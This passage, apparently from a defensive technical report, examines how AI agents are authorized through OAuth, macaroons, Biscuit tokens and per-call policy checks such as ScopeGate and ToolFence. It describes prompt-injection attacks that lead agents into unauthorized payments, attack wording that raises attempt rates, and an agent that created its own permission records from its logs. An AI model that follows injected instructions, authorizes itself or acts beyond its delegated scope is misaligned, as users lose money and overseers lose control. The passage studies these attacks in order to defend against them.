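An agent can also produce the false approval itself. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers fed an agent's log of its own actions back into its memory. The agent created 171 permission records based only on those log lines, compared with four in a control condition. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, however, and the larger effect was a 14-point fall in legitimate work.

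### Whether better-trained models would solve it

Some evidence suggests that the problem may shrink as developers train models to recognize manipulation and question doubtful requests. Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every prompt injection in the Trajectory Labs test. In the study by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.5 disclosed restricted information in three of nine runs, while four other models did so in all nine.

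But Llama 3.3 70B, one of the oldest models in that study, had the fewest disclosures, with one in nine runs. Newer models were not reliably safer, though nine runs per model is too few for a firm ranking.

A defense's success against one set of attacks may also be weak evidence that it will stop another. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a short note on a web page led browser agents on two production models to authorize something the user's task did not mention, such as a grant of access, in all 73 runs without a defense. When the service that received the request compared it with the user's task, the agent still sent the request every time, but none of the 70 attempts succeeded.

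Even the 0.09% attack success rate in the Trajectory Labs test would be too high for a bank's password check. An attacker could cheaply send 10,000 hostile invoices, and at that rate about nine would succeed.

Unauthorized requests are harder to address through training than redirected agents are, because a model cannot tell from a question alone whether an employee may see a sealed bid. A better-trained specialist might have tried to check, but it would still have needed a system that knows the employee's permissions. Once that information is available, ordinary code can often check the request against it, as Quarkslab's repaired tool does.

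Better judgment would help most where nobody can write the rule in advance. If a user tells the payment assistant to settle the outstanding invoices, a policy can cap the total and restrict payments to known payees, but it cannot determine whether a new electrician's first invoice is genuine. The user still has to rely on the model's judgment or their own for that payment.

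## Delegation chains and credentials that can only be narrowed

Some bad payments should be easier to stop than a fake invoice from a new electrician, because the user never authorized any payment. In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, the user asked only for a summary, but a finance subagent sent money. The main agent had not passed on that restriction with the task.

Engineers have designed credentials that carry such restrictions. They are meant to let each agent in a delegation chain (the sequence of principals between a person and the final action) pass on less authority than it received, but never more. Security researchers call this narrowing attenuation.

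### How a read-only request becomes a payment

The table shows what each party in the invoice example knows when a stranger's email leads to the payment.

| Party | What it receives | Does it know the task was read-only? | Does it know a stranger asked for the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Nothing yet | Yes | No |
| Main agent | The user's request and the email | Yes | Yes, if the model keeps track of its sources |
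| Finance subagent | An instruction to pay | No | No |
| Payment service | A payment request and a valid credential | No | No |

Only the main agent has both facts, and the stranger's text has influenced that agent. The payment service could have refused if it had received either fact.

Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem. The main agent summarizes the task for the subagent, the subagent turns the summary into a tool call, and each rewriting can drop a limit that the user set. They recommend tracking who passed authority to whom and, separately, where the content behind an action came from. A credential can carry the record of delegation along the chain, but it helps much less with tracing content, since even a very narrow token does not record whose text prompted the call.

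A 2026 O'Reilly article describes two common outcomes when one agent hands work to another. The second agent either reuses the original token, which permits too much, or acts without a token traceable to the user.

### OAuth tokens and Token Exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. Suppose Ana wants the payment assistant to read invoices stored with her bank. The assistant sends her to the bank's authorization server, where she logs in and agrees. The server then gives the assistant an access token with a scope, such as `invoices:read`, and an expiry time. The token may also have an audience, which is the service that should accept it.

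Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program can trade one token for another. The finance subagent's software would send the authorization server Ana's token, a token that identifies the subagent, and the address of the service it wants to call. If the server agrees, it issues a new token, whose main fields might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
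  "aud": "https://bank.example.com",
  "scope": "payments:send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "main-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top `sub` field names Ana, for whom the request is made. The outer `act` field names the agent now acting for her, and the inner one names the agent that acted before it. If the software sends Ana's token without one for the subagent, the new token names only Ana. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the bank cannot tell from the token that anyone else is acting.

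Under the standard, a service that decides on access must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the bank must not base its decision on the inner field, which identifies the main agent. Even if it could, the field would not help much, because it does not record what that agent was allowed to do, so the bank could not tell that its task was read-only.

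The authorization server is therefore better placed than the bank's payment service to catch the lost restriction. It can check that Ana's token covers only `invoices:read` and refuse to exchange it for one that can send payments. Jones and colleagues suggest using limited scopes to reduce abuse, but they leave it to the server's policy whether the new token must be narrower than the old one. The server also has no exchange to refuse if the finance subagent already holds its own payment credential.

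Two Internet-Drafts, working documents that are not yet standards, are intended to make the recorded chain more dependable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that Token Exchange has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain over several exchanges, and define six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the chain each discloses. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to represent the user and the acting agent across several kinds of token.

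### What MCP's July 2026 rules cover

MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) identifies six refinements in the July revision but no fundamentally new concepts.

The rules are strictest about which servers may accept a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the MCP server it wants a token for, and requires that server to reject tokens issued for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token to another service. If an invoice server needs the bank's API, it must get a separate token from the bank's authorization server. A compromised invoice server therefore cannot simply replay Ana's token at the bank.

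This prevents the reuse of one token along the chain, but it does not make the next token narrower. The rules do not require anyone to compare the invoice server's token for the bank with the one Ana's assistant presented. They also define no field for recording which agent delegated a task to which.

Within a single connection, authority can grow. Suppose the assistant holds a token for `invoices:read` and calls a tool that also needs `payments:send`. The server replies that the scope is insufficient, and the client asks for a new token that covers both:

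S_new = S_old ∪ S_required

The union keeps the client from losing permissions it still needs and having to request them again. But the procedure has no step for giving up `payments:send` after the payment, so a long session may accumulate every scope it has ever needed.

Authorization is also optional in MCP, and many servers omit it or implement it badly. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites Zhou and colleagues, who examined 7,973 live remote MCP servers and found that more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

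### How macaroons narrow authority

A macaroon is a bearer token to which any holder can add restrictions. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built it from HMAC, a standard, easily computed function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Producing the right code without the key is practically impossible, and the code does not reveal the key.

The service that issues the macaroon keeps a secret key K and gives the token a public identifier. The signatures then form a chain:

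s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sₙ = HMAC(sₙ₋₁, restrictionₙ)

Suppose Ana's bank issues macaroon A17, which permits payments from her account. The assistant adds two restrictions to the macaroon and passes it to the finance subagent. The subagent adds a third restriction and passes the macaroon to a payment tool.

| Who acts | What they add | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The identifier A17 | s₀ = HMAC(K, "A17") |
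| Assistant | Payee is the plumber | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee = plumber") |
| Assistant | At most $240 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ 240") |
| Finance subagent | Before 18:00 today | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 18:00") |

The payment tool receives the identifier, the text of the three restrictions and s₃, but not the earlier signatures. When the tool requests a payment, the bank recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₃. If they match, the bank checks the request against each restriction. It would accept a $240 payment to the plumber at 17:30 and refuse the same payment at 18:05.

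The tool can add a fourth restriction, such as the invoice number, by computing s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "invoice = 118"). It can do this without the bank's help because it already has s₃.

To remove the deadline, the tool would need s₂, which it cannot work out from s₃. To change $240 to $24,000, it would need s₁ in order to recompute everything that follows. It could add a new restriction of "amount ≤ 24000", but this would achieve nothing because the bank requires every restriction to hold, including the original limit. If Aₙ is the set of actions the token permits after n restrictions, and Cₙ is the set that the latest restriction allows, then:

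Aₙ = Aₙ₋₁ ∩ Cₙ, so Aₙ ⊆ Aₙ₋₁

A harness can apply this same intersection rule to a parent agent and its subagent, but here the bank enforces it, so it still works when the agents run in different companies' software.

A macaroon could have stopped the payment in the invoice example. If the main agent's credential had carried the restriction "operation = read" and the finance subagent had received only that credential, the payment service would have rejected the payment request. The macaroon would not have helped if the subagent also had a separate payment credential.

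The assistant also still has the broader token that the bank issued. Narrowing the subagent's copy does nothing if a malicious invoice misleads the assistant itself, or if the subagent can read the assistant's stored credentials, which is a real possibility when both run on the same machine.

The bank also has to understand each restriction, and the macaroon design does not supply a language for writing them. Slides by Madden (2024) describe using ordinary OAuth fields, such as scope and expiry, as restrictions, but also list the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

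### Biscuit tokens and workload-bound credentials

Checking a macaroon's signatures requires the secret key, so only the target service can do it. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead. According to its specification, *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*, any service that knows the issuer's public key can verify the token. A company could therefore issue one token that several of its services check independently, without letting them create new tokens.

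A Biscuit consists of blocks. The first block grants rights, and each later block adds checks that a request must pass. The holder can append a block but cannot remove one without invalidating the signature.

A later block may also contain statements of fact, so the design has to prevent a holder from adding a new right. In the specification's example, the first block grants the right to read `file1`, and the holder appends a block stating a right to read `file2`. When the holder asks for `file2`, the service refuses the request because by default its check counts only rights from the first block and from the service itself.

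Biscuit also has a common language for writing restrictions. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that macaroon restrictions were hard to work with because each developer had to invent a way to write and test them. An issuer or holder can seal a Biscuit so that nobody can narrow it further.

Macaroons and Biscuits are normally bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can do whatever its restrictions allow. A workload-bound credential is tied to a private key that belongs to one workload, meaning a particular running program. The program must use the key to prove its identity when it presents the token, so a stolen token is useless without the key. OAuth has two extensions for this, mutual TLS and DPoP. SPIFFE, a separate standard, gives workloads identities and can replace their keys automatically.

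| Credential | Can a holder narrow it without the issuer? | Who can verify it? | Does a stolen copy work elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Yes | The target service | Yes, within its restrictions |
| Biscuit | Yes | Any service with the public key | Yes, within its restrictions |
| Workload-bound OAuth token | No | A service that trusts the issuer and checks the program's key | No, unless the thief also has the key |

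Binding a token to a workload does not protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still runs in the right program and can use the right key. Surapani and colleagues note that having a key does not show that the model chose the tool for an authorized purpose.

Binding and narrowing are more useful together. In the O'Reilly article's example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeper passes the request to a banking agent. The article says that only the banking agent should have authority over the bank account, but also that every subagent should have fewer permissions than its parent. Taken literally, these aims conflict, because the bookkeeper would need payment authority to pass some of it on.

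Restricting who may use the token can resolve the conflict. The payer could add "only the banking agent may present this" before giving the token to the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper could then pass the token on but not spend with it. Birgisson and colleagues describe a similar use of macaroons, in which a token sent by email works only for its intended recipient, even if other people read the message.

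### Four frameworks and eight requirements

In an August 2026 study, Dantuluri and Sundi examined how much of this protection common agent software provides by default. They covered MCP and three agent frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. By their demanding standard, an agent must stay within its delegated authority even if an attacker controls everything its model writes.

Dantuluri and Sundi rated LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP against eight requirements, but the evidence differs between products. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and checked whether tool calls outside the task went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they only inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the authorization specification.

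| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person | No | Partly |
| Narrow authority at each handoff | No | No |
| Bind credentials to one workload | No | Partly |
| Issue short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Revoke authority promptly | No | Partly |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | No | No |
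| Make access decisions outside the model | No | Partly |

The ratings for MCP are less certain than they appear in the table. A second table in the study gives MCP no credit for replacing keys or revoking authority, but partial credit for logging. According to the text, MCP provides no record of delegation between agents, yet both tables give it partial credit for tracing authority. The "yes" for short-lived credentials seems generous because MCP only recommends them. However, the study consistently reports that MCP does not narrow authority at each handoff.

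The column of noes is less damning than it looks because none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own controls. But a developer would be wrong to assume that the framework will confine a subagent. The LangGraph result is the best supported because it comes from running the software, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* independently found that LangGraph does not check the arguments of individual calls by default.

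### A broker that narrows each token

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and their tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and bound to the receiving agent's workload. It checks every tool call against the token and logs the delegation chain. Unlike the holder of a macaroon, an agent has to contact the broker each time it delegates. This makes the broker a central point of failure but gives the operator one place to log and revoke tokens.

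Dantuluri and Sundi ran 2,000 random scenarios in which an attacker controlled a subagent, in a test environment with 8,100 possible combinations of a tool action and a resource. When all agents shared one broad bearer token, the subagent could reach all 8,100 combinations in every scenario, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker.

The size of this difference means little in itself, because 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that Dantuluri and Sundi chose to delegate and 8,100 is the size of the environment they built. They acknowledge this and put more weight on the subagent's reach not depending on the size of the environment. The test shows that the broker enforced the limits it was given, but not how narrow those limits would be in a real company.

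The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, as any working signature check should. In a more informative test, it blocked all 11 deliberate attacks on its design, which included removing a restriction, widening one and using a token derived from a revoked one. In a separate test, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity succeeded in using a stolen token, so the protection against theft is only as good as the system that verifies those identities.

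Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. A broker on another machine would add network delay, but probably little compared with the time a model takes to respond.

Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents. They have not released the broker, connected it to any of the frameworks they studied, or tested it with a live model. VotalAI's product applies the same principles through different mechanisms, so these results do not measure how well the product works.

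### Revoking authority during a task

A token that was appropriate for an agent's first action may not be appropriate for later ones. Ana may change her mind while her agents are working. Surapani and colleagues list other reasons to revoke an agent's authority, such as the end of the task, a leaked credential, a change of model or a detected prompt injection.

Revoking the original token may not stop a subagent. Suppose the main agent's token expires at 10:00, and at 9:50 the finance subagent exchanges it for a new one that lasts an hour. Ana cancels the task at 9:55, and the authorization server revokes the main agent's token. The subagent's token may keep working until 10:50, because the Token Exchange standard allows implementations to pass the revocation on to derived tokens but does not require it.

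Short token lifetimes limit the problem. The first example token in the Token Exchange standard lasts 60 seconds. At that lifetime, Ana's cancellation would take effect within about a minute, as long as the server refused to issue replacements. An eight-hour job would need 480 tokens, but the broker in Dantuluri and Sundi's test took only 5.4 microseconds to issue each one.

For long tasks, clients often hold a refresh token, which lets them get new access tokens after the user has left. Tabata notes that MCP's July revision clarifies how clients can request refresh tokens. Short-lived access tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen copy, but they don't stop an agent that can keep renewing its access. To stop the agent, the server has to revoke the refresh token as well.

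Macaroons can be revoked in several ways. Birgisson and colleagues suggest giving them lifetimes of only seconds, or adding a restriction that requires recent confirmation from a separate revocation service. If Ana cancelled, that service would stop confirming and the bank would refuse the next payment, even from an agent several handoffs away.

Each block in a Biscuit token has its own revocation identifier. A token that an agent narrows and passes on still contains the earlier blocks, so a service that rejects one block's identifier also rejects every derived token that contains that block. The service needs an up-to-date list of revoked identifiers, which the format leaves to an external system, according to *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*.

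Cancelling a credential does not stop the program that was using it. If someone shuts down a supervising agent, its subagents may keep running unnoticed. For example, a finance subagent left running after its payment credential is cancelled might still send emails with a different token.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that shutting down a supervisor also shut down its subagents. It also proposes a maximum running time for every agent and caps on the number of subagents and their API calls. The time limit is an important backup because a supervisor that crashes may never send the shutdown signal. The report adds that the system must interrupt the agents if permissions change during a task, since a check at the start would miss the change.

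### Choosing a narrow scope

A credential can preserve a restriction only after someone has written it. "Pay the plumber at most $240 today" translates easily into conditions on the payee, amount and date. "Settle the outstanding invoices" is harder to translate because nobody knows the payees or amounts until an agent has read the mailbox.

If the assistant writes the restrictions after reading a malicious invoice, it may name the attacker as the payee. Every later agent and the bank would then enforce the wrong limit. A safer design would take the payees from a list that Ana had approved before the assistant opened any mail. The assistant could then pay her regular plumber, but not the new electrician until she added them to the list.

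Surapani and colleagues discuss PAuth, a system that derives narrow permissions from the user's request. They warn that the request may be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could lead to broader permissions than the user intended. If permissions are too narrow, the agent has to keep asking for more, and a tired user may eventually grant broad ones.

Even an accurate scope may not reflect why an agent is acting. The O'Reilly article compares an agent that reads a financial report to summarize it for an executive with one that reads the same report and sends figures to an outside charting service. Both need permission to read the report. Permissions that are harmless individually can also allow harm when combined. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines a person's calendar, location, email and contacts to infer relationships that no single source disclosed.

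The plumber's token can also be misused. It permits payments of up to $240 before 18:00, but none of its three restrictions limits the number of payments. A confused agent could pay the plumber ten times and send $2,400, and every request would pass the bank's checks. To prevent this, the bank would have to record that it had already accepted the token. That record would not stop the bank from paying for a repair that the plumber never made.

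## Checking each tool call outside the model

A payment token limited to $240 protects the user only because the bank checks each request against that limit. If a service doesn't check requests this way, another program has to do so before the agent's tool call takes effect.

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent has a tool named `issue_refund`, which takes an order number, an amount and a destination account. The shop decides once, during setup, whether to give the agent this tool. Each call then raises the separate question of whether the agent may send that amount to that account. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* calls the choice of tools "capability gating" and distinguishes it from per-call authorization.

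A tool call can be correctly formed without being authorized. Software can confirm that a refund's amount is a number and that its account is a string of text, but an $80 refund to `acct_ATTACKER_999` passes both checks, just as an $80 refund to the customer does. If the tool runs after only these checks, the model has in effect authorized the refund by writing the call.

### Three frameworks that check only the form of a call

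The June 2026 audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* covered three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The researcher traced what happens in specific versions of the public code after a model produces a tool call. By default, none of the three checks the call's actual argument values against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails.

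LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model named, usually check the types of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but they can't rely on a callback's return value to block it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and, if it doesn't, returns a "not found" result to the model without raising a security alert.

Stripe's toolkit has two additional controls: a list of permitted actions and the scope of the API key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies.

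The researcher also demonstrated the gap with real LangChain tools connected to a mock merchant account. A fixed malicious call replaced the model's output, and LangChain's normal path changed the merchant's payout account to the attacker's. A second demonstration reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex.

The audit covered only public code and default settings, and the researcher does not describe the results as software vulnerabilities. That seems fair, because a general framework cannot come with a list of the accounts each shop may send refunds to. But the framework could still require the developer to supply a rule before it exposes a tool that moves money.

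LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes an optional component that developers can add to pause calls to chosen tools until a person decides on them. Since version 1.3.3, the component can also test a call's argument values, for example to let small refunds run immediately and make large ones wait. The test can only pause a call or approve it automatically, so it cannot refuse a call by itself.

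LangChain runs this test again when the agent resumes. If the result has changed, perhaps because the test depends on the time of day, the tool can run even though the reviewer rejected the call.

The audit did not examine the MCP server that Stripe hosts. Stripe's page *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* labels refunds, money transfers and currency conversions on that server "Human confirmation", but not subscription cancellations or invoice updates. Stripe also advises users to turn on tool approval in their client. It planned to stop accepting full-access keys on the server in December 2026, which would limit what an agent can access but would not check whether a particular refund is right.

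### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

The missing check matters only if models produce unauthorized calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* reports results for 27 models from a companion test, in which injected text presented a dangerous action as a necessary step in the user's task. The test ran in a sandbox that kept money and secrets from leaving, so the rates below count attempts, not successful thefts.

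| Group | Mean rate of attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 low-cost models | 0.603 | gpt-4o-mini 1.000, glm-4.5-air 1.000, gemini-3.1-flash-lite 0.980 |
| 15 flagship models | 0.189 | glm-5.2 0.087, gemini-3.1-pro-preview 0.000 |

The low-cost average is about 3.2 times the flagship average, but rates vary a lot within each group, and the researcher gives no confidence interval for the difference. The three low-cost examples are among the worst, since the other nine must average about 0.47. Some flagship models also had high rates. The researcher grouped the models by cost because companies seem likely to use cheaper ones for high-volume work, but has no data on which models companies run.

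The wording of an attack greatly affected how often models attempted the unauthorized action. Mistral-large attempted it in 2.7% of trials when the instruction was crude and in 45.9% when the action appeared to be part of the task. For glm-4.7, the rate rose from 28.3% to 100%. A developer who tests an agent only with crude attacks could easily conclude that it needs no further protection.

### ScopeGate's decision procedure

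ScopeGate, the control proposed alongside the audit, is a short piece of ordinary code that runs between the model and its tools. It receives the tool name, the arguments and some trusted information from the application, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the shop's policy for one customer's session permits refunds of up to $100, only to `card_118`, the card that paid for the order. The policy also requires an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so that the payment service can avoid paying twice. The table shows how the procedure handles two calls.

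| Check, in order | $80 to `card_118`, with a key | $80 to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, with a key |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy list this tool? | Yes, continue | Yes, continue |
| Is every restricted argument on its list of permitted values? | Yes, continue | **No, refuse** |
| Is the amount a finite number from 0 to 100? | Yes, continue | Not reached |
| Is the required idempotency key present? | Yes, continue | Not reached |
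| Has the call passed every check? | **Yes, allow** | Not reached |

ScopeGate refuses tool calls by default. The first line of its procedure rejects calls to any tool missing from the policy, and any error during the procedure also causes a refusal.

The third check accepts an amount only if it lies within the range. An earlier prototype instead rejected amounts above the ceiling, which let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value for which every size comparison is false. The researcher found this bug during testing and fixed it.

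ScopeGate's check against repeats confirms only that a key is present, so the payment service still has to detect reused keys. ScopeGate also checks each argument separately, so if the policy listed two customers' cards, a refund for one customer's order could go to the other customer's card. A separate policy for each session would be safer.

ScopeGate allowed none of the 48 unauthorized calls in a fixed test set, which included altered names, wrong data types and unusual amounts. In a second test, a GLM-5.2 model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, nine malformed calls and two harmless calls, and ScopeGate allowed none of the unauthorized ones.

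Correct code should produce these zeros, since an account is either on the list or not. The tests were mainly a search for programming mistakes, and they did find the NaN bug. They provide less evidence about how often a real shop's policy would block legitimate refunds. ScopeGate refused none of 10 legitimate calls, but with so few, the true refusal rate could be as high as 26%.

The more persuasive result comes from a simulated payment agent. Two low-cost models, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini, attempted an unauthorized payout in 10 out of 10 trials. ScopeGate blocked every attempt, so its protection did not depend on the model resisting the attack.

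### Why the policy must come from outside the model

Malicious text in a customer's email can change which account the model proposes, but it can't change a list of permitted accounts that the shop loaded from its own records. The list would lose this protection if the model could edit it, just as Ana's list of payees would if her assistant wrote it after reading her mail.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* excludes model output from every part of the policy, even during drafting, and requires the policy to stay fixed throughout a conversation. This also covers a model whose developer or supplier has tampered with its weights, because ScopeGate can refuse a bad account regardless of why the model proposed it.

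The agent should not be able to choose which policy applies to it. In the design from *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the platform supplies the agent's identity separately from the arguments the agent writes. The owner's policy sets the maximum permissions, and an agent-specific policy can only remove some of them. When a rule blocks a call, the agent is told nothing about the rule. This makes it harder for an attacker to probe the policy, but also for a well-behaved agent to correct a mistake.

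Someone has to write all these rules, and a shop's refund policy may need to differ for each customer. Several systems therefore let a model write the policy before the agent reads any outside content. *Sapien* (2026) generates its policy from the user's task alone. This breaks the strict rule against model-written policies, but it prevents an attacker's emails and web pages from influencing what the model writes.

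### ToolFence combines fixed rules with a model judge

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, use a model both to draft the policy and to fill gaps in it later. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. ToolFence works in three steps:

1. An isolated model reads the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It writes a permission for one payment of $100, with the recipient taken from that bill.
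2. Ordinary code compares each call with the permissions. A call to pay "Mallory", a name from an unrelated message, fails because the recipient did not come from the bill.
3. If no permission covers a call, a separate model decides whether to add one. It sees whether each argument must come from the user, from a particular tool or from the agent. Its instructions are to refuse if the agent could invent a sensitive value, such as a recipient.

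After the third step adds a permission, the agent has to propose the call again, and the ordinary code checks the call's actual values. Text from a tool can supply a value for an existing permission but cannot directly create a new one.

Li, Cao and Xiao removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed. They also tested a model judge that reviewed every call and was given the origin of the call's arguments. The table shows their results for Llama 3.3 70B on 800 cases.

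| Configuration | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Judge on every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| ToolFence without value checks | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without new permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

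The fixed rules provided most of the protection. When the code stopped comparing argument values, attackers could use a permitted tool with a recipient they chose, and their success rate rose to 24%. The judge mainly allowed legitimate work to continue. Without it, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defense, because the first draft of the policy omitted steps the agent needed.

Running a judge on every call was almost as effective against attacks as the full system, and the difference could be due to chance. But it required about three times as many judge calls and took twice as long.

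On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, ToolFence cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero. The agent completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 66.3%. On a subset of these tasks, it took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as with no defense. With CaMeL, a stricter system that tracks how data moves through a task, it took 12.95 times as long.

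ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, where an attack unfolds over many emails, search results and calendar entries. It reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. That was the best result of any defense tested, but the remaining rate would be far too high for a payment system. Li and colleagues say that scattered instructions can make a malicious action look like a necessary step, which may lead the judge to approve too broad a permission.

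The fixed checks, which involve no judge, also failed in a separate test, where they let through five of 285 unauthorized proposals. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". Because the user had supplied the account, a check on its origin could not detect the fraud.

### In the application, in a gateway or in the service

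A check covers only the tool calls that pass through it. As *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* points out, hiding a tool from an agent is not enough if the agent can still call it. The shop could put its refund check in three places.

LangChain's optional component runs in **the application**, where it has access to the conversation and can compare a refund with what the customer asked for. It covers only that application, so it doesn't check refunds from a second agent or an overnight script that has the same Stripe key. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the coverage from such wrappers as best effort, because it depends on how each agent is built.

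**A gateway** is a separate program that relays calls from many agents to their tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial version in March. An example in AWS's *Policy Overview* lets a user named `refund-agent` make refunds only below $500. When a call arrives for a $450 refund, the gateway takes the username from the login token and the amount from the call. Both match the rule, so the refund goes ahead. A $500 refund would match no rule, so the gateway would refuse it by default.

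This example rule does not compare the refund with the order's price, so a $450 refund on a $20 purchase would also pass. The gateway also has a log-only mode, which records what it would have decided without blocking anything. This is useful for testing a policy, but a company that forgets to switch modes afterward is unprotected.

An agent that holds the payment service's own key can bypass the gateway. *Mandato* (2026) prevents this by having the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway. Even then, a gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a gateway cannot control what code does inside a sandbox, so the effects of a permitted command need separate limits.

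**The service** can check a refund immediately before carrying it out, whichever agent sent it. It can also look up the price of the order and any earlier refunds, but it usually does not receive the user's instructions to the agent. PAuth, described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), sends the user's signed task to each participating MCP server, where the request is checked against it. Requests to other servers, or directly to the ordinary API behind a participating server, would avoid this check.

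| Place | Main advantage | Route left open |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Has the conversation | Other programs with the same key |
| Gateway | Covers many agents with one policy | Direct connections and effects inside a permitted call |
| Service | Covers every agent that uses the checked interface | Other interfaces and services without the check |

For refunds, it makes sense to put the firm limits in the service and check the user's purpose in the application or a gateway. A mistake in the application could still cause a bad refund, but only within the service's limits.

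### What 21 proposed systems lack

Alongside their tests of commercial products, Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems that let users set permissions for an agent. They looked for three properties:

- 12 systems required little effort from users, for example by accepting rules in plain language.
- 11 based their policies on a formal method, which gives each rule a precise meaning.
- 12 enforced policies deterministically, so a model did not decide whether each action complied.

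Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three, and they name AC4A and PRUDENTIA as the closest. AC4A lacks a concrete formal basis and relies on outside tool providers for enforcement, while PRUDENTIA asks the user for too many decisions.

The survey lists one system, FORGE, in all three groups, which complicates this conclusion. FORGE may still fall short of "fully" because a model translates the user's plain-language policy into formal rules. If so, the survey identifies a real difficulty. Letting a model interpret their wishes saves users effort, but reliable code will then enforce the model's mistakes too. ToolFence, which came out after the survey, has the same weakness.

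None of the 21 systems had a proof that its enforcement code was correct. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) has since provided a partial proof for its own system, whose core runs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program. The proofs assume that the system handles one call at a time, and they do not cover the surrounding Python code or show that the rules match what the user wanted.

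The survey also found that only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Most commercial products did better on this point. The survey ended in early June 2026 and relied on following citations to select relevant systems, so it may have missed some.

### Fifty payments of $99

Even a perfect check on each call can have the same gap as the plumber's token, which did not limit the number of payments. Suppose the ceiling is $100 per payment, and an agent makes fifty payments of $99 to a permitted account, each with a new idempotency key. ScopeGate would allow all fifty, for a total of $4,950.

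*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an innocent version of the same problem. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day, and makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each purchase is allowed on its own, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. A more accurate check on individual purchases would not help, because the call does not include the earlier spending.

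The system therefore has to remember what it has already allowed. Let S be the total so far today and a the amount of the next payment. The rule becomes:

Allow the payment if a ≤ 100 and S + a ≤ 250, then set S to S + a.

| Payment | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $99 | Allow |
| 2 | $99 | $198 | Allow |
| 3 to 50 | $198 | $297 | Refuse |

The agent can now spend $198 instead of $4,950. But the rule may fail if two payments arrive together. After the first $99 payment, two more could each be checked against the same $99 total and approved, because each alone would raise it to $198. Together they would raise it to $297. To prevent this, ToolFence checks the remaining allowance and reserves part of it in a single step that no other call can interrupt.

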